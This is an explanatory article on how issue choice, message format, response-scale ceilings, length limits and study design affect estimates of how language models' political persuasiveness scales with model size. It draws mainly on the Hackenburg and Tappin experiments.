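# How issue choice and message format affect estimates of persuasion scaling in language models

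## What a persuasion scaling estimate measures

Persuasion scaling is the relationship between a language model's size and its power to change people's opinions. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and can then write its own. Developers have built steadily larger models, and the larger ones do better on many tasks, though not all. Researchers want to know whether larger models are also more persuasive, especially about politics, and they usually summarize the answer in one number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, reports that persuasiveness rises by around 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training.

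Persuasiveness cannot be tested automatically against an answer key, as mathematical ability can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that it shows up only in the attitudes of real people. Every estimate therefore comes from a survey experiment, and the researchers must decide which political questions to argue about and what form the argument takes.

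### The experiment

As in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people recruited online either to a model that tries to persuade them or to a control group. They then ask all participants how much they agree with an *issue stance*, a specific policy position such as abolishing the US electoral college.

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same 24-model study, describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of ten US issue stances. They then randomly assigned 75% of participants to read a message by a language model, 5% to read one by a human writer, and 20% to a control group that read nothing. For each person in the AI group, they randomly selected one of four model size bands, a model within that band, and one of the three messages that model had written on the person's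 issue. Because the smallest band contained 14 of the 24 models and the top bands only two each, each of the largest models had about seven times as many readers as each of the smallest. All participants then answered four questions about their assigned stance on a scale from 0 to 100.

The *persuasive effect* of a model is the difference in average agreement between people who saw its arguments and the control group, in percentage points (pp) on that scale. Because participants are assigned at random, the groups start out alike in party, temperament and opinion if there are enough people in them. A later gap between their averages therefore reflects the message, plus some chance variation. The researchers also adjust for party, ideology and political knowledge, which makes the estimate more precise.

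That study used a *single message*, a fixed text that the participant reads without replying. The other common format is a *conversation* of several turns, in which the model can respond to what the participant writes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults talk with a model for two to ten turns and asked for their views before and after. The effect is still the difference between the treated and control groups at the end, not the change from before to after, because people who answer the same question twice may shift for reasons unrelated to the persuader. The earlier answers only make this estimate more precise.

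A persuasive effect of 6 pp is an average change on the scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved six points, or one person in ten might have moved sixty. To convert scale scores into votes, a researcher has to divide the scale into support and opposition, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) does for a proposal on universal basic income.

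### Size and training

A model's size can be measured in three ways. *Parameters* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts; current models have billions of them. *Training tokens* are the words and pieces of words in the text that the model learns from. *Effective compute* is the estimated number of arithmetic operations in pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from that text. It depends on both parameters and tokens, and for nearly all the open models in the conversational study it equals six times their product.

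Models rank differently by parameter count than by training compute. Meta's Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters, which puts it close to Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. But Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the Qwen model. By training compute, Llama3-8B is close to Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters.

Developers of the leading commercial models don't disclose parameter counts or training compute, so researchers have to guess. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters each for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, while noting unconfirmed reports of around 1.7 trillion. They got similar results with other assumptions, up to and beyond a trillion. In the conversational study, they used outside estimates of compute, and for GPT-4.5 they relied on industry insiders' remarks that its training took about ten times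 the compute of GPT-4. Size estimates are therefore least certain for the largest models, which interest forecasters most.

Models also differ in *post-training*, the stage after pre-training that shapes how they follow instructions and converse. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the conversational study with university partners, reports that two versions of one commercial model, released seven months apart and equal in scale, differed in persuasiveness by more than the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. If larger models also tend to get better post-training, a plain comparison of models will attribute the effects of both to size. Researchers can address this by giving all models identical post-training, but only with open models, not finished commercial products. In the single-message study, they trained every open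 model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses.

### From effects to a slope

Once each model has a persuasive effect and a size, the remaining step is to fit a line through the points. Take some invented numbers. A control group averages 50 on the scale, and readers of messages from three models average somewhat more:

| Group | Average agreement | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
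| Control | 50 | – |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 54 | 4 pp |
| Model with 10 billion parameters | 56 | 6 pp |
| Model with 100 billion parameters | 58 | 8 pp |

Each tenfold increase in model size adds 2 pp to the persuasive effect. This is the *scaling slope*, the change in persuasive effect for a given proportional increase in model size or training compute. The effect in pp equals 4 + 2 × log₁₀(*N*), where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The points for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters lie on a straight line when the graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, because such an axis spaces these sizes equally.

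The straight line can mislead readers who forget that the parameter axis is logarithmic. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds 9 billion and yields 2 pp, or about 0.22 pp per added billion. The next 2 pp take 90 billion more, at about 0.02 pp per billion, and the 2 pp after that would take 900 billion. A logarithmic trend therefore shows diminishing returns, in that each added parameter contributes less than the one before. In this example, every tenfold increase still adds 2 pp and every doubling adds 0.6 pp, whatever the model's size. Diminishing returns do not by themselves imply a ceiling, because the line never flattens out.

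Real data are noisier, and researchers fit the line in two stages. They first estimate the effect of each message or model against the control group, then regress those effects on the logarithm of model size, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. They can also check whether a straight line is appropriate. In the preprint of the conversational study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared it with a flexible curve and kept the line because the curve was not significantly better at predicting models left out of the fit. The number of models matters as much as the number of participants at this stage. Even if a study has tens of thousands of participants and estimates each model's effect precisely, the slope can still be uncertain if there are few models or most are of similar size.

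Some papers report the slope per unit of the natural logarithm, which is about a 2.718-fold increase in size, and others report it per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is 2.303 natural-log units, so multiplying the first kind of slope by 2.303 converts it to the second. The single-message study reports 1.26 pp per natural-log unit of parameter count, or 2.90 pp per tenfold increase. The conversational study reports 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The single-message slope is therefore steeper after conversion, although the unconverted figure is smaller.

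Even the converted figures are not directly comparable, because one is per tenfold increase in parameters and the other is per tenfold increase in compute. If a developer multiplies parameters by ten and keeps the training text the same, compute also rises tenfold, so a gain of 2.90 pp per tenfold increase in parameters is also 2.90 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer also uses ten times as much training text, compute rises a hundredfold, and the same gain is only 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute. These two figures alone are therefore not enough to determine which format has the steeper slope.

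### Level and slope

The *level* is the average persuasive effect at a given model size. In the invented example, the level at 10 billion parameters is 6 pp. In the single-message study, it was 5.77 pp for a model of average size in the sample. If researchers repeated the invented experiment on other issues and found effects of 8, 10 and 12 pp, the level would be 4 pp higher at every size and the slope would still be 2. If they instead found effects of 5, 6 and 7 pp, the level at 10 billion parameters would still be 6 pp, but the slope would fall from 2 to 1.

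Much evidence about persuasion concerns only the level, meaning how persuasive a given model is. If an experiment finds that one model persuades better in conversation than through a single message, it shows that format changes the level for that model. To learn whether format changes the slope, meaning how much persuasiveness increases with model size, a researcher has to test at least two model sizes in each format and compare the gain from size between formats.

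Some design choices, such as the choice of control group, change the level of the estimated effects but cannot change the slope. In the single-message study, the control group read nothing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which tests newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Swapping one control for another would change the estimated effect of every model that shares it by the same amount, so the slope would stay the same.

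Other cases are harder to classify. If every effect in the table were half as large on another set of issues (2, 3 and 4 pp), the slope would fall from 2 pp to 1 pp, but the largest model would still be twice as persuasive as the smallest. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this ambiguity about their own issues in their preprint on single messages, but leave it unresolved. If doubling a model's size adds 1 pp where effects are large and 0.5 pp where they are small, the returns to size differ in absolute terms but may reasonably count as similar in relative terms. The absolute difference is what matters for forecasting an election, though the relative one may be more informative for a theory of why larger models persuade better.

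A *moderator* is a feature of the study or the audience that changes the size of an effect. In this literature, the word is applied to two different effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model, the conversation design and the subject domain as moderators of the level of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues apply the word to the slope, which is how much persuasiveness changes with model size, when they call for research on how personalisation and multi-turn interaction "moderate the association between model size and model persuasiveness".

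### What depends on the slope

The most obvious use of a scaling estimate is forecasting. Hackenburg and colleagues extend the line fitted to their conversation data to models with ten and a hundred times the compute of 2025 frontier models, and predict gains of 1.59 pp and 3.19 pp, respectively, over a starting level of 10.6 pp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts its figure of 1.8 pp under the heading "Changes in coming years", but cautions that evaluations may overstate or understate persuasive effects. Such forecasts depend on the type of curve fitted as well as its slope. The single-message researchers assumed that frontier models had 300 billion parameters and extrapolated to models up to a hundred times larger. Their best-fitting curve implied a gain of about 1 pp, while another that fitted somewhat less well implied perhaps 5 pp.

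The slope also affects who gains from the technology. If persuasiveness rises quickly with model size, whoever controls or can rent the largest models has an advantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues give this concentration of power as a reason for measuring the slope. If it rises slowly, the worry is instead that many more people could run a persuasion campaign, because a small model that runs on a laptop would do nearly as well.

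The experiment estimates the slope for particular models arguing about particular issues, in a particular format, with a particular group of people. Both uses treat that slope as a property of the models, but the same models might have produced a different slope on other issues or in another format.

A study often cannot show how a design choice affects its slope, because it held that choice constant, even though the researchers usually report the choice openly. In the single-message study, every model was told to write about 200 words, a length chosen for continuity with earlier research. The data therefore cannot show what slope 1,000-word messages would have produced, and adding participants would not help, because they would all read messages of the same length.

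The same study varied the issue, so its data can show differences among its ten stances. But Hackenburg and colleagues chose stances on which the average Democrat and the average Republican held fairly moderate views, so that participants would have room to move on the response scale. That precaution is sensible, but it means the study provides little evidence about issues on which one party already agrees almost unanimously.

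Testing newer models does not remove the difficulty. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four leading models as of August 2025, but only in conversations about immigration and the minimum wage. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an argument by the communication scholars Dehnert and Mongeau that persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems with different degrees of interactivity. If they are right, levels of persuasion measured with single messages cannot be compared with levels measured in conversations. Slopes could still be comparable if the same models were tested in both formats and the gap between formats was about the same at every model size. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the gap might vary with size, because larger models could plausibly have persuasive capabilities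 that a 200-word text could not bring out.

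## How study design can change a scaling slope

The invented models with effects of 4, 6 and 8 pp follow the line

effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(size)

with *a* = 4 pp, *b* = 2 pp and size in billions of parameters. Here *a* is the effect of a model with 1 billion parameters, and *b* is the scaling slope. To compare two study designs, let *M* equal 1 if the study has some feature, such as conversation, and 0 if it does not:

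effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(size) + *c* × *M* + *d* × *M* × log₁₀(size)

The feature adds *c* to the effect of the 1-billion-parameter model and *d* to the slope. If *d* is zero, the feature changes only the level, so the lines for the two designs are parallel.

A design can also distort the estimate of *b* without changing the true line, for example if the larger models happen to argue about easier issues.

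### Receptive issues

People are easier to persuade on some issues than on others, perhaps because they have thought less about them. Suppose an issue's receptivity, *r*, multiplies the effect of every model:

effect = *r* × (*a* + *b* × log₁₀(size))

On an issue with *r* = 2, the three models have effects of 8, 12 and 16 pp, so the absolute slope doubles from 2 to 4 pp per tenfold increase in size. The relative slope, which is the absolute slope divided by the effect at a chosen size, stays the same. At 10 billion parameters, it is one third on both issues (2/6 and 4/12). If the second issue instead added 4 pp to every effect, the absolute slope would stay at 2 pp but the relative slope would fall to 2/10, or one fifth.

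*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. So if model size and issue both affect persuasion, the scaling slope must differ between issues on at least one of these scales, and researchers have to say which.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Both groups gain 5, but the first group's outcome doubles while the second's rises by a third. Bulbulia advises researchers to choose the scale before estimating anything, and notes that methodologists recommend the additive scale for most policy questions because differences in outcomes are easier to act on.

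To find out whether receptivity multiplies effects, researchers need to test at least two model sizes on each of many issues and plot each issue's slope against its level. The points will lie on a straight line through the origin if receptivity multiplies every effect, and on a horizontal line if issues only add a constant. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the correlation between level and slope across their ten issues, but the 95% interval ran from −0.43 to 0.86, which is too wide to be of much use.

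### Participants near the end of the scale

A participant who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Take two models, one ten times the size of the other, that would move an undecided person by 8 and 12 points. For each participant,

measured effect = the smaller of (the model's full effect) and (100 − prior attitude)

| Prior attitude | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
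| 50 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 90 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The ceiling reduces the larger model's measured effect more, because larger shifts are more likely to reach the top of the scale. In a sample with half the people starting at 50 and half at 90, the slope would be 3 pp instead of 4. A still larger model, able to move people by 16 points, would also move those who start at 90 by only 10. The three models' effects in that group would be 8, 10 and 10, which level off even on a logarithmic axis, so a researcher could easily conclude that larger models had stopped getting more persuasive.

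Choosing issues on which average opinion is moderate helps leave participants room to move toward the message's position, but an average of 50 can also come from a sample with half the people at 5 and half at 95. The single-message study cannot rule this out directly, because participants gave their opinion only after reading the message. Researchers who also ask beforehand can compare slopes among people with different amounts of room to move. They can also have the model argue against each participant's initial view, as the chatbot always did in the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, so that everyone has plenty of room to move.

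A small effect among people near the top of the scale may be due to the ceiling, or it may be that people with extreme views hold them firmly and would be hard to persuade anywhere on the scale. Researchers can test this by arguing the opposite stance to people at 90, who then have 90 points of room to move. If they still barely move, the strength of their attitude is the likelier explanation.

Shrinking percentage effects are also poor evidence of a ceiling, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticizes an analysis that used them this way. A constant gain of one point is a 50% increase for someone who starts at 2 and an 11% increase for someone who starts at 9, with or without a ceiling. A cluster of answers at exactly 100 among people who heard from the larger model would be better evidence.

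### Limits on length

Larger models may persuade better partly because they know more relevant facts, and a short message leaves little room to use them. If each claim adds 0.2 pp, then

effect = 0.2 × the smaller of (claims the model can offer) and (claims that fit)

Suppose a smaller model can offer 5 relevant claims, a larger one can offer 20, and each claim adds 0.2 percentage points to the persuasive effect. With no limit on message length, the effects are 1 and 4 points, a difference of 3. If the message has room for only 10 claims, the difference falls to 1 point, and with room for only 5, it falls to zero. Any slope that remains at the five-claim limit must come from something other than the number of claims, such as the larger model choosing better ones.

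The 0.2 pp figure is invented, though it is not far from the 0.30 pp per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in their conversational study. The assumption that every claim adds the same amount is more doubtful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 added about as much as going from 10 to 20.

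When a change of format shortens all messages in proportion, its effect on the slope depends on how persuasion relates to the number of claims. Suppose both models make half as many claims, averaging 2.5 and 10 instead of 5 and 20. If each claim adds a constant 0.2 pp, the gap between the models falls from 3 to 1.5 pp. If persuasion instead depends on the logarithm of the claim count, the gap depends only on the ratio of the two counts, which is still four to one, so the slope does not change. A limit of 5 claims closes the gap under either assumption.

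A model can write more in a conversation than in a single message because it writes again at every turn. In the first experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the median chatbot wrote 614 words over a conversation, about three times as many as in a standard single message.

Researchers could test this mechanism by randomly assigning length limits to models of different sizes and counting the claims each model makes. They would also have to check that the models follow the limits. *AI out-persuades expert humans* told models to keep their messages to about 51 words, but some consistently wrote too much and others too little, and the researchers had to adjust the instructions daily to get the average right. If small models exceeded a limit that large models followed, the small models would have more room for claims, and the study would underestimate the slope.

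### Easy and hard tasks

A message in broken English, or one that argues for the wrong side, is unlikely to persuade anyone. Suppose that every competent message has an effect of *m* and every incompetent one has no effect. If *p* is the share of a model's messages that are competent, then

effect = *p* × *m*

Suppose the largest possible effect, *m*, is 8 percentage points, and the share of it that a model achieves, *p*, is one half at 1 billion parameters and 1 at both 10 and 100 billion. The effects are then 4, 8 and 8 points. Size makes no difference beyond 10 billion parameters because the task is too easy. Researchers will therefore find a positive slope if they include the smallest model, but no slope if they test only the two larger ones.

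Something like this may have happened in the single-message study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the largest models already scored perfectly on coherence and staying on topic.

Holding a conversation is probably harder than writing a single message, because the model has to keep track of what the participant has written and respond to it while still arguing for the same side. Suppose a conversation has an effect of 8 pp if every reply is good and no effect if any reply is bad, and that a smaller model handles 95% of turns properly and a larger one 99%. With one turn, their average effects are 7.6 and 7.9 pp, a difference of 0.3 pp. Over seven turns, the smaller model gets through 70% of its conversations without a bad reply (0.95⁷) and the larger one 93% (0.99⁷), so their effects are 5.6 and 7.5 pp, a difference of 1.9 pp. The slope is about six times as steep, even though neither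 model has changed in how well it handles each turn.

Real participants are surely more forgiving than the example assumes, so it exaggerates the effect. The effect also depends on models still making mistakes, so conversation would not steepen the slope for this reason among models that all converse almost flawlessly.

Researchers can look for a competence threshold by scoring the models' output in each format and checking whether size still matters among the models that pass. This comparison is only suggestive, because models that pass may differ from the others in many ways besides competence. Researchers could test the role of competence more convincingly by discarding incoherent and off-topic messages before anyone reads them, or by having software screen each reply in a conversation before the participant sees it. If the slope disappeared, competence would be the likely reason for the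 original slope.

### Unequal assignment

Now suppose that size makes no difference whatsoever. Every model has an effect of 4 pp on a resistant issue and 8 pp on a receptive one, but the researchers test the larger model mostly on the receptive issue:

| Model | Share of tests on resistant issue | Share on receptive issue | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 75% | 25% | 5 pp |
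| 100 billion parameters | 25% | 75% | 7 pp |

The estimated slope is 2 pp per tenfold increase in model size, although the true slope is zero. This error equals the difference in effect between the issues (4 pp) times the difference between the models in the share of tests on the receptive issue (0.5). If the larger model had argued mostly about the resistant issue, an error of the same size would have hidden a real slope of 2 pp.

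Within an experiment, random assignment of issues prevents differences between issues from distorting the scaling slope. In the single-message study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models of every size argued about all ten issues in similar proportions. Combining experiments can introduce the distortion, because the newest and largest models tend to appear in the most recent experiments, which may use different issues.

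The usual remedy is *study fixed effects*, which give each study its own value of *a* while all studies share one value of *b*. The slope then comes only from comparisons between models in the same study. Suppose study A finds effects of 4 and 6 pp for models with 1 and 10 billion parameters. Study B uses issues on which every effect is 4 pp higher, and finds 10 and 12 pp for models with 10 and 100 billion. A single line fitted to all four points has a slope of 4, whereas study fixed effects give the correct slope of 2.

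Study fixed effects remove anything that raises or lowers all of a study's effects by the same amount, such as a different control group or more persuadable participants, but they do not remove differences in slope. Suppose study A finds effects of 6 and 8 percentage points for a smaller and a larger model, and study B's issues double both effects to 12 and 16. The slope is then 2 in study A and 4 in study B. If the studies have equal weight, the pooled estimate is 3, which is wrong for both sets of issues. Fixed effects also do not separate the effect of model size from that of post-training if the larger models in a study also have better post-training.

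Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the three experiments in their conversational study, using a fixed effect for each experiment. The first experiment's scaling analysis used ten issues with moderate public support, while the other two experiments drew on 697 issues. The first experiment also tested the most models, over the widest range of sizes. Based on the paper's compute estimates, it accounts for about three-quarters of the within-experiment variance in log model size, before any weighting for precision. The pooled slope therefore probably reflects the ten issues much more than the 697.

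Researchers can detect unequal assignment from the number of participants for each combination of model and issue alone. If one model appears in two experiments, they can also use it to estimate how much the level of persuasion differs between them. To see whether the slope differs, they need at least two shared models of different sizes.

### Randomising size and design together

The decisive test of whether a design feature changes the slope is to randomise the feature and the model's size in the same experiment. In the simplest version, participants encounter either a small or a large model, in either a single message or a conversation. Here are some invented results, for models that differ tenfold in size:

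| Format | Small model | Large model | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 4 pp | 6 pp | 2 pp |
| Conversation | 7 pp | 11 pp | 4 pp |

The *interaction*, *d* in the earlier equation, is the difference between the two gains, 4 − 2 = 2 pp. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic when they test two drugs in one trial. In the notation of *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, the additive interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, or here 11 − 7 − 6 + 4. The multiplicative interaction is (11 × 4) / (7 × 6), or about 1.05, which is close to the value of 1 that means no interaction. A researcher with these results could correctly report either that conversation doubles the absolute slope or that it hardly changes the relative gain from size.

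Researchers need a control group to estimate the multiplicative interaction but not the additive one. A control that both models share cancels out of the gain from size. The ratio of two effects, however, depends on how large each effect is, which researchers can only measure against a control.

Such tests need many participants. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each of the four groups has 1,000 people. The standard error is about 0.9 pp for the difference between two groups and about 1.3 pp for the interaction, which combines the uncertainty of all four. If the true interaction were 2 pp, the experiment would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance about two times in three. With 4,000 people per group, it would miss about one time in eight.

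Researchers also need several models of each size, with the same post-training if possible. With just one small and one large model, the interaction could be due to some difference other than size.

The first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* randomised both the model and the prompt. A prompt to persuade with information lowered GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking the chatbot's side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, but slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's effect, from 18.5 to 19.2 points. The same design choice can therefore help one model and hurt another. But the developers do not disclose the models' sizes, so the result can't show how the prompt affects the scaling slope.

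Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an interaction with model size and found a steeper slope among models they had post-trained uniformly than among those their developers had post-trained. The two sets contained mostly different models, so other differences between them could also explain the gap.

Researchers can randomise some moderators, such as format, length limit and issue, but not others, such as prior attitude. Bulbulia distinguishes interaction, the joint effect of two interventions, from effect modification, in which one intervention works differently in different groups. If the slope is flatter among people with strong views, the strength of those views may not be the cause, because such people may also be older or better informed.

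The response scale can create an interaction or hide one. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call interactions "removable" if they appear or disappear with scaling decisions, and they list bounded scales with floor and ceiling effects among the cases where this matters. Domingue and colleagues (2022) warn that a statistical model based on wrong assumptions about the outcome's scale tends to produce false interactions. The scale can also change how models rank. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* on the five-point agreement scale, but it beat GPT-4.1 once the researchers reduced the answers to support or no support. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether an interaction appears on more than one reasonable scale. Even an interaction in which the larger model does better in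 one format and worse in the other needs this check, because rescaling individual answers can reverse the order of two group averages, as it did for Grok 4 and GPT-4.1.

Two issues are not enough to show how issue choice affects the scaling slope. A steeper slope on veterans' healthcare than on immigration could come from how receptive people are, from ceiling effects or from how much the models know about each issue. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose running the same experiment on many topics drawn at random from a larger set. Testing small and large models on every sampled topic would give estimates of the average slope across the larger set and of how much the slope varies between topics.

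## Experiments with single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiment on single messages in April and May 2024, with 25,982 US adults and 24 language models. Each participant who saw an AI argument read one text of about 200 words. The two strongest models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were frontier models at the time, but their developers have since replaced both several times. The study is still the main evidence on how persuasiveness rises with model size when a model writes only one short text.

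### The 24-model study

The other 22 models were open, meaning anyone can download and retrain them. They had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon). A family is a set of models that one developer built in several sizes, usually with the same architecture and similar training text, so comparing models within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing models from different developers.

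A model that has only been pre-trained is bad at following instructions. Developers also release versions with further training, but it is often unclear what data they used. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore started from the pre-trained versions of all 22 models and gave them the same further training, known as *instruction-tuning*. To choose the training examples, they ran a pilot with 2,325 participants. They tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on each of three public datasets and compared these with Meta's own tuned version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, and the researchers picked the dataset whose tuned model wrote messages closest to 200 words.

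The developers of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did their own post-training, so these two models, at the top of the study's size range, differ from the others in more than size. If the developers had trained them to be less persuasive, the estimated slope of persuasiveness against model size would be too shallow. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, because both models complied fully with the requests and training a model to argue badly would probably damage related skills such as creative writing.

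Each model wrote three messages on each of the ten issues, from three slightly different prompts, for a total of 720. For comparison, the researchers added ten human-written messages, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in earlier research.

About 19,500 people read an AI message. Because the size bands held unequal numbers of models, each of the 14 smallest models had only about 350 readers, while each of the four largest had about 2,400. Each message by a small model had only about a dozen readers, far too few to measure its effect precisely. The second stage of the analysis, a *random-effects meta-analysis*, therefore fits one line through all 720 estimates and gives the noisy ones less weight. It allows the average effect to differ between messages, models and issues, and the slope to differ between issues. It also accounts for the control group shared by all messages on an issue,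 since an unusual control group would shift all their estimates together.

### The average slope

The average effect was 5.77 pp (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). Larger models were more persuasive, with an estimated increase of 1.26 pp (0.65 to 1.87) per natural-log unit of parameter count. This equals 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 4.3 pp, a nearly threefold range.

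The researchers found no evidence that adding squared or cubed terms, which would let the line bend, improved the fit. The slope was also robust when they allowed for differences between model families and when they left out the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages readers were much more likely to recognise as written by AI.

The effects of individual messages still varied after accounting for model size and issue, with a standard deviation of 3.4 pp, more than the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters. The slope for model size also varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 pp per natural-log unit.

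Hackenburg and colleagues concluded in the preprint that frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This conclusion depends more on direct comparisons between models than on the slope. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and Llama-2-13B also came close to Opus. The slope does not imply the same conclusion, since a gain of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters is half the average effect. The same line predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters will beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 pp.

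These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison between a model with 350 readers and one with 2,400 has a margin of error of about 2.8 pp and would fail to detect a real gap of 3 pp nearly half the time. The best performers among the 20 models with 40 billion parameters or fewer also probably did well partly by luck. Still, a gap as large as the predicted 4.7 pp would usually have been detected. Either Qwen1.5-7B is unusually persuasive for its size or the true curve flattens somewhere above 7 billion parameters.

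For the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues examined the second possibility by fitting five curves to the participants' answers. The best fit was a *log-logistic* curve, which rises and then levels off towards a maximum. The table compares the curves on AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that penalise complexity, and on the average error in predicting the results of a model the researchers had left out. Lower values are better on all three.

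| Curve | AIC, relative to best | BIC, relative to best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear (the preregistered line) | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve performs clearly better than the straight line on AIC, but only slightly better on BIC and prediction error. Prediction error is probably the fairest test here, because AIC and BIC treat thousands of participants as separate evidence about the curve's shape, when only 24 models determine it.

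The log-logistic curve predicts a gain of 1.25 percentage points for a model with 30 trillion parameters over one with 300 billion, whereas the preregistered line predicts 5.8 points. There is little evidence for choosing between them, because any flattening near the top depends on four models, two of them of unknown size. When the researchers assumed that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, support for the curves that level off increased. This is expected, because assuming larger sizes moves the same effects further right on the graph.

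### Task completion

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and use of moral and emotional language to see why the larger models did better. None of these significantly predicted persuasiveness. But every prompt had asked for about 200 words, so length had little chance to affect the results.

The *task-completion score* did predict persuasiveness. It gives a message one point each for being legible, being on the assigned topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgments. GPT-4's scores matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the whole set. The match was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the assigned side.

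According to the fitted curve, models with an average score of 2 or less were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models had higher scores, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had the maximum of 3. When the researchers added the score to their main analysis, the slope for model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while the score remained a significant predictor.

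One explanation is that size helps only because larger models more reliably write coherent messages on the right topic. Task completion would then be a *mediator*, meaning that size raises task completion, which in turn raises persuasiveness. Larger models cannot outscore a frontier model that already gets 3 out of 3 on task completion, so further increases in size would add little persuasiveness. This is the main reason, apart from the shape of the curve, why Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that a ceiling was near.

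The evidence for mediation is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They randomly assigned participants to models, but the models' sizes and task-completion scores were not randomly assigned, so a third factor could raise both the score and persuasiveness. Models that write more coherently probably also know more about the issue and choose better arguments. The researchers measured neither of these abilities, so the score may be a proxy for them.

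The score rises among small models and then stops at 3, whereas the logarithm of size keeps rising. If persuasiveness also levels off among the larger models, any measure of quality that levels off at about the same point will fit it better than size does and appear to account for the size effect. Even a measure of spelling accuracy might do this. A slope that is no longer significant after adjustment may also still be positive, because 24 models are too few to separate the effects of two variables that rise together.

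The result is more convincing for the smallest models, whose messages were sometimes incoherent or off topic. These basic failures probably explain part of the average slope of 1.26 pp, and current models rarely make them, at least in a task this short.

### A ceiling on models or on 200 words

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling on persuasion of about 12 percentage points across all ten issues combined. This limit could exist because larger models have no better arguments. It could equally result from the task, if 200 words are too few for a larger model to add anything, or if one text from a stranger can change people's views only so much.

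The maximum task-completion score doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because a dull message can be legible, on topic and on the right side and still have plenty of room for improvement. The human messages are somewhat more informative. None of the 24 models significantly outperformed them, even though the human writers and the frontier models must have differed in what they knew. A limit on how persuasive 200 words can be would produce similar results for humans and models, but the results would also be similar if the models had learned to argue like the people whose writing they trained on. The sample of human messages was also small, at ten.

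Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that 200 words might not show everything a larger model can do. They also warned that the ceiling could be higher for models trained specifically to persuade, since they had not tried to train theirs this way. Their later work on conversation makes it less likely that the ceiling reflects a limit on how far people can be persuaded. The technology news site The Decoder reports that conversations in that work were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. That is a difference in overall persuasiveness, and it does not settle whether larger models would outperform smaller ones if they had more room.

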